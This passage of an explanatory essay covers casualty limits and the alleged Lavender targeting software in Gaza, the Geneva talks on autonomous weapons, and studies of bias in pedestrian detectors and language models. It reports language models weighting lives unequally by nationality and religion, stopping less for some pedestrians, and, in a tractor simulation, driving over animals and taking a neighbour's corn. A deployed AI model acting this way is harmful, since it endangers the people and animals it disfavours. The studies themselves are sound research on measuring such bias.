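Sharkey also objects that nobody has a unit for measuring proportionality. The law requires civilian lives to be weighed against military advantage but sets no ratio between them. Arkin leaves that ratio to people, who set the importance of the target and fill in the table beforehand. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, Arkin stresses that a robot soldier acts only in support of a mission someone has given it, so that "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop". But that person has to set the figures before anyone knows who will be in the street or whether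 a convoy's crew is about to surrender, which would change the advantage of destroying it.

Armies set limits on civilian deaths long before anyone proposed programming such limits into a robot. The American general Peter Gersten said in 2021 that in the war against Islamic State, the number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. To carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Officers had to ask somebody more senior before exceeding a limit of this kind, but a limit can also be treated as standing permission for any strike below it, so that nobody has to think further about those strikes.

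### The allegations about Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers describe a standing permission of this kind in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. It draws on six unnamed officers who served in the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people in Israel.

According to the officers, software called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list had 37,000 people on it, most of them suspected junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. After that, the officers say, they could adopt the list without looking at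 the underlying evidence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to make sure the target was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. By comparison, under 4% of sprays in the Felixer trial at Sturt hit the wrong target. An army that attacks when someone is 90% likely to be a militant acts as if killing a misidentified person were at most nine times as bad as sparing a junior militant. That ratio doesn't account for anyone else in the building.

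The true error rate may have been higher, because officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90% correct, and a lower cut-off adds another 1,000 of which 60% are correct. (These numbers are invented.) The share of errors on the whole list then rises from 10% to

(100 + 400) ÷ 2,000 = 25%.

A check done before the change would still show 10%. The boundary was also already vague. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians.

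The check on sex protected women whom the software had wrongly marked, but not men. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, since the militant groups have no women in their military wings. One officer said that the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

### A permitted number for each rank

The army often attacked these men while they were at home with their families. The officers say that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case separately. For some battalion and brigade commanders it authorised more than 100, and in one strike about 300. One officer told +972 Magazine, "We had a calculation", with separate figures for brigade commanders, battalion commanders and so on.

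In this calculation, as in Arkin's table, the permitted harm rises with the importance of the target. With the values his team invented, a target of the lowest importance justifies no civilian deaths, so the governor would have blocked strikes on junior militants in their family homes. But anyone with the authority to fill in the table could have entered 20 instead of "none", and the same software would have allowed the strikes.

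The limit probably caused more deaths than the errors in the list did. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army strikes 100 such targets, and the software has wrongly marked ten of them. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Perfect software would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and saved 110 civilians. The other 900 would still have died, because they were with real militants and the limit allowed those strikes. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have prevented all 100 strikes.

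One officer defended the software in terms close to Arkin's. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier". But two of his colleagues described the mood or the policy on casualties as vengeful. If angry people set the casualty limit, the software will still apply it, and can do so thousands of times.

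### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects most of this. Its statement, published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. The military says it uses no AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also says that Hamas hides its fighters among civilians, which the six officers partly confirmed.

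Much of the statement concerns what the directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. The denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army ranked the results, set a threshold and had used the system in 2021, but he insisted that people made the final decisions.

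The best later evidence concerns the limit and comes from Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, which reports an investigation by The New York Times. The newspaper's journalists interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that an order issued on the afternoon of 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. According to Country News, the military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after the attack but said that its forces had consistently acted within the law.

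According to Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the investigation also found that officers used a crude statistical model to assess the risk to civilians. A limit of 20 civilians therefore applies to an estimate. If the model puts 15 people in a building where 40 are sheltering, the strike counts as within the limit.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total. The Israeli army used to cap the number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, but it removed that cap, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, or more than 2,000 people in all. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the software made mass bombardment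 look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

The evidence on Lavender is weaker. The 10% error rate and the 20-second checks depend on the accounts of unnamed officers, though these are detailed and come from people who used the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. In September 2026 the German site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about a legal analysis, not a court ruling, that found Lavender in breach of the laws of war. According to the officers, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes by April 2024, partly because of American pressure.

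### Unequal weight without a score

Lavender scored possible targets but not bystanders, each of whom counted as one death. A limit on bystander deaths that rises with the target's rank still protects some bystanders less than others. Suppose the limit is 5 for a junior militant and 100 for a brigade commander, and a family of six lives above each. The army must spare the first family but may kill the second, though the families may differ only in who lives downstairs and may not know who that is.

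A defender of such limits can reply that each civilian still has the same weight, and only the value of the target differs. The law itself allows more harm for a greater advantage. In symbols, if a target has the value V and each civilian death the weight w, the most deaths that an attack can justify is

limit = V ÷ w.

A commander worth 20 times as much as a junior militant would then have a limit 20 times as high, with w unchanged.

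This reply fails when the limit changes but the target doesn't. One officer said that the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after a week, which made it hard to attack families at home, and that the army then raised it again. The value of a junior militant, V, presumably changed little from one week to the next. If it stayed the same, w tripled when the limit fell to five and dropped again when the limit rose. A child's life therefore counted for three times as much after the limit fell, although nobody had entered a value for it.

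The same formula can be used to compare armies. An American limit of zero for a low-level commander gave civilians strict priority over that target, while a limit of 20 for a junior militant gave each civilian's death at most a twentieth of the weight of the militant's. The formula also suggests testing whether an army ranks people by nationality by asking if it would keep the same limit when the bystanders were its own citizens.

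A ban like Germany's on using personal characteristics would not prohibit any of this, because the only fact the rule uses about bystanders is how many there are.

### The decision in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it is binding.

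Most governments at the conference wanted more. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty, and campaigners counted 98 countries that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold concludes that countries serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called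 the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software like Lavender. UN guidance defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. But according to the officers, a person approved every name on the list, if only after a 20-second check, and pilots dropped the bombs. The ICRC wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which would at least raise the question of whether 20 seconds is enough. Each army would still decide how many civilian deaths to permit, because the law on proportionality applies to every strike but sets no figure.

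## Unequal weight that nobody wrote down

An army that permits 20 civilian deaths per airstrike has to issue an order, and journalists can later find it. A car can put children at greater risk than adults without any such order, because its camera software misses children more often. Language models, which some engineers want to use to drive cars, can also treat people unequally even though nobody gave them a ranking of whom to favor. Because there is no written rule, outsiders have to find these differences by testing.

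### Which pedestrians the camera misses

A pedestrian detector is a classifier that draws a box around each person in a camera image. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two people labelled the clearly visible pedestrians by apparent sex and as children or adults, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age. For skin tone, the team used 3,513 existing labels for a collection of American images.

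These are the shares of pedestrians that the detectors missed, averaged over all eight. (They come from the revised version of the paper, whose findings differ from those of the first draft.)

| Pedestrians | All images | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
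| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Age made by far the largest difference. Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suspect size is the reason, since children fill fewer pixels and the detectors mostly missed people who looked small in the image.

The images contained only 591 children, and the night-time figure is based on about 70 of them. To check whether the imbalance between children and adults had distorted the result, the team discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap remained. They did this only with the test images, so it doesn't show whether training the detectors on more children would narrow the gap.

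The detectors found men and women equally well by day. At night, six of the eight missed women significantly more often than men, though the average gap was only 3.4 points. Skin tone made little difference overall, though three detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people.

An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), compared two skin-tone groups in the same American collection and found a disadvantage for people with darker skin that neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained. Both results can be right, because the two teams tested different software and a bias in one detector may not appear in another. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends such testing to pedestrians' poses and how much of the body is hidden, both of which matter for a child crouching behind a parked car.

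Li and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between two groups' miss rates, which can be misleading. The detector Cascade RCNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a gap of 21.4 points. Another, PRNet, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, a gap of 16.6 points. By this measure PRNet is fairer, although it misses more than twice as many children.

### From a missed child to a collision

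A miss in a single image rarely causes a crash, because a car takes many images every second. If each miss were a matter of independent chance, a detector that overlooks 44% of children would overlook the same child in ten successive images only about once in 3,700 attempts:

0.44¹⁰ = 0.00027.

But a child who looks small and dark in one image looks almost the same in the next, so the car tends to miss the child in several images in a row. It usually detects the child eventually, when the child is closer and fills more pixels.

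Suppose that at night a detector first registers an adult 1.75 metres tall at a distance of 24 metres. A child 1.10 metres tall reaches the same height in the image only at

24 × 1.10 ÷ 1.75 = 15 metres.

Under the braking assumptions used for Bendel's car, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop. It stops in time for the adult and hits the child at about 29 km/h. The braking rule and the number of pixels the detector needs are the same for both.

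A detector can also give children less weight by underestimating the probability that one is there. As before, a braking threshold of 10% makes a miss count as much as nine needless stops. Suppose that when the software reports a 10% chance that a small shape is a child, the actual chance is 20%. The car then brakes for children only when the actual chance reaches 20%, as if missing a child were only four times as bad as a needless stop. Nobody chose that lower weight, and someone reading the code would find only the 10% threshold.

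All the images in these tests came from cameras, so the miss rates don't apply to a car that also has lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should reduce the extra risk at night, including the gap between women and men if poor lighting causes it. Being small would still be a disadvantage. With beams a tenth of a degree apart, an adult 60 metres away reflects about 70 of them and a child about 30. Thirty is still far more than a kitten reflects at that distance, so lidar should help children considerably even if adults remain easier to detect.

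### Asking a language model whether to stop

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text, and some also accept images. Engineers are interested in using them in cars because they may cope with odd situations that nobody programmed them for. But the models learn from what people have written and done, and people don't treat all pedestrians alike. In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

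Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether models do something similar. They started with photographs of pedestrians who were about to cross, had a model describe each scene, and deleted any mention of the pedestrian's sex, which left 3,157 scenes. They then added one characteristic at a time, such as "female" or "blind", and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Since nothing else in the description changed, any difference in the answers came from the added words.

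They could not alter photographs so neatly. For models that accept images, they selected the pictures in which a model had already answered that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car had to stop for this to be safe. They then asked separately whether the car should stop and what sex, skin tone or religion the pedestrian probably had. These are some of the differences:

| Model | Input | Higher stopping rate | Lower stopping rate |
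|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | Sex not mentioned: 92% | Woman: 61% |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Other disabilities: at least 99.6% | Paralysed: 95% |
| Mistral | Text | Woman: 98% | Man: 97% |
| Qwen-3-VL | Images | Woman: 35% | Man: 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | Fair white skin: 7% | Dark skin: 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Images | Indian: 50% | Most other groups: below 4% |

The models' rankings differ. Qwen-3 stopped least for women, while its relative Qwen-3-VL stopped more for women than for men. The most consistent result was that all four text models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. Qwen-3 stopped for them in only 10% of scenes. Perhaps the models inferred that a paralysed person would not step into the road, although the pedestrian was described as trying to cross. GPT-4o, by far the largest of the four, stopped nearly every time, and its rates for different religions differed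 by about half a percentage point.

The image results are weaker. Depending on the model, the typical stopping rate was only 1% to 30% in scenes where the same model had just answered that stopping was necessary, which would make these models unfit to drive even if they had no biases. The models also guessed each pedestrian's group themselves, so clothes or surroundings may have influenced both the guess and the decision to stop. GPT-4o's safeguard against stereotyping made it refuse to guess, so this part of the study could not test it for stereotyping.

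The team's method of turning probabilities into decisions may exaggerate the differences. They took whichever answer had the higher probability, so the car stopped only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 50%. If that probability is close to 50% in many scenes, adding one word can change the decision in a large share of them. With a threshold of 2%, the car would probably have stopped for nearly everyone, and the differences would have been smaller.

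Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from a description before the driving model receives it, because models tended to stop more often without them. This would take some care, since the model that described the photographs mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked.

Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics in unavoidable crashes would not cover any of this. A car that keeps some people waiting longer at the kerb has not yet endangered anyone, though people who wait too long may take more risks when they cross.

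### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure directly how much weight language models give to different people. They described two states of the world, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and asked the model which it would prefer, "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

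The team then looked for values that would predict the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing X over Y is

Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) ÷ √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Finally, they fitted a curve for each country, which shows how the value rises with the number of lives N:

value = a × ln N + b.

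With the logarithm, going from one life to two adds as much value as going from 100 to 200. The exchange rate is how many lives in one country have the same value as one life in another.

Suppose the curve is 0.5 × ln N + 1.15 for Japan and 0.5 × ln N for the United States. (These numbers are invented.) One Japanese life has a value of 1.15, because ln 1 is zero. To match it, the number of American lives must satisfy

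0.5 × ln N = 1.15, so N = e^2.3 = about 10.

This ratio depends heavily on the slope a, which measures how much the model responds to numbers at all. If every variance is 1, a difference of 1.15 means that the model saves one Japanese person rather than one American about 79% of the time. The same preference produces very different exchange rates:

| Slope a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|
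| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | About 100 |

If a model's choices depend little on whether one person or ten would be saved, even a modest preference between countries will make it appear to value some nationalities enormously more than others.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o weighted about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. The team notes that the model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly.

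They argue that these answers are not random. Larger models contradicted themselves less, and the largest showed circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in under 1% of the sets of three sampled. GPT-4o's values also stayed much the same when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

Because the number of lives varies, these rates are closer to moral weights than the values from the Osnabrück driving experiments are. They could in principle be used directly in a weighted sum, but only if the model would make the same trade when lives depended on its answer.

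### When "no preference" is an answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on a scale. When the scale had four points and no neutral position, some countries ranked above others. When they added a fifth point for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

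The Moral Machine survey led to the same dispute, because most people chose to treat men and women equally when given that option. But "no preference" is also the answer that companies would train a model to give, so it doesn't prove that the model would treat people equally in a task that never mentions equality. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not exactly repeat the original analysis.

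*Utility Engineering* offers a partial reply. A model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome is labelled "A". Averaging its answers over both orders turns this habit into an even split, and the team found that this made the models' other choices easier to predict. On this view, a model can express indifference even in a forced choice. If GPT-4o were completely indifferent between countries, its averaged answers should have been even, but they were uneven.

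Both sides can be right about GPT-4o. It may slightly favour some countries when it has to choose, but tend to call them equal when it can. If the curve is shallow, even a slight preference can produce a ratio of ten to one.

The wording is also a problem, because the model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, which is not quite the same as whom it would save. Good news about one group doesn't imply that anyone in the other group died. One critic reran the experiment with options that each stated who would live and who would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two, and from about six Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the apparent inequality disappeared. *Utility Engineering*'s first author says that letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much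 closer to one.

Later studies make it less likely that a model has a single fixed set of weights. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries change with the setting it is used in. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that coherent preferences were rare when models had to make trade-offs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, in which a model estimates what a person would pay for various things. It concluded that no single set of values can faithfully summarise the answers.

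The blogger Arctotherium applied a method similar to Mazeika's to newer models, and reports in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex, while the rest placed much less value on white people, men or both. The objections about forced choice and wording apply to these results too. The bias is also the reverse of what Yoldas and colleagues found in Qwen-2.5-VL, which stopped more often for people it identified as white. These were different models, but the contrast is a reason not to predict how a model will drive from its answers to a questionnaire.

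### Tractors, pigs and opossums

Questionnaires about animals have the same limitation. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), language models judged the use of animals to be wrong in 49% of cases when it was for fur, but in only 28% when it was for meat. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) instead had nine models each run two simulated tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could either drive over the animal without penalty or go round it, which usually took 2 units of fuel.

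The tractors had more than enough fuel to avoid every animal. Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel, and all nine models avoided almost every rock, so they could evidently take fuel losses into account. A model that consistently drives over a pig to save 2 units is acting as if the pig's life were worth less than a fifth of the damage from hitting a rock.

The team ran the game with two sets of instructions. In one, the crew's score depended partly on "your morality", which the instructions left undefined. The other omitted this. Neither told the models that animals affected the score. These are the shares of encounters in which the model drove over the animal:

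| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions omit morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A few lines of text determined whether the first five models spared nearly every animal or killed most of them. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn while driving over only three animals in 712 encounters, so sparing animals did not require giving up the harvest.

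Other text could weaken the effect. Adding four points about how the tractor works that didn't mention animals raised the kill rate of Claude Sonnet 5 from about 3% to 18% and that of Gemini from about 4% to 39%. A real vehicle would need far longer operating instructions. The word "morality" also did nothing to stop the models from taking a neighbour's corn. Brazilek and colleagues think this is because the game paused to offer a choice about each animal but never presented the corn as a moral question.

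The models differed more when detours used more fuel. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when going round them used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8, roughly as expected from a weighted sum of harm to animals and fuel use. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals when detours used the most fuel, which is closer to giving animals strict priority over fuel.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and over boars more often than pigs. If they had no tendency either way, all nine would lean in the same direction with a probability of only

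2 × (1 ÷ 2)⁹ = 0.4%.

A boar presumably suffers as much as a pig. The team suspects that the models are partly protecting the farmer's property, and American crash reports also treat pets as property. According to Brazilek and colleagues, Jotautaitė and others had found the opposite tendency in written answers, with models more willing to justify harm to farmed animals than to other animals. The categories of animals differed slightly, but the models' written answers again predicted their actions poorly.

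HarvestBench sets animals against fuel and has no people in the field, so it cannot give an exchange rate between a pig and a person. Mazeika and colleagues' method could produce one, because it can compare any two outcomes, and they name animal species among the possible subjects. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimates the values that models place on saving lives across religions, countries and animal species. It reports a gap between the values estimated from a model's choices and the model's behaviour, so even a precise rate might not predict what a tractor would do.

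### From the simulator to the street

None of these tests involved a moving vehicle. Li and colleagues used recorded images, Yoldas and colleagues used text and photographs, Mazeika and colleagues collected single-letter answers, and the tractors existed only in software. Yoldas and colleagues cite work by Hundt and others that found discriminatory behaviour in models set up to control robots, and they think their own results point to a significant risk for real cars. Their warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any car on the road has treated a pedestrian worse because of a language model.

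The evidence on detectors is closer to real driving. The images came from cameras on vehicles, and one of the eight detectors, YOLOX, extends a series that Apollo's automated driving systems use. A carmaker might train its own detector on far more children, add lidar and track each person from one image to the next. A testing authority could check whether children are still at a disadvantage by driving the car towards an adult dummy and then a child dummy in the same clothes, and measuring where it starts to brake each time.

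A language model in a real car would also have less time than the models in the tractor game. Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% of animals when it could reason before answering and 94.3% when it could not, with the same instructions about morality. DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned for an average of 1,720 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that takes 17 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 240 metres. An emergency decision would have to come from a model that hardly reasons at all, or from a separate braking system that stops for any person. That system would ignore sex, religion and nationality, but it would still rely on a detector, and might brake later for a child than for an adult.
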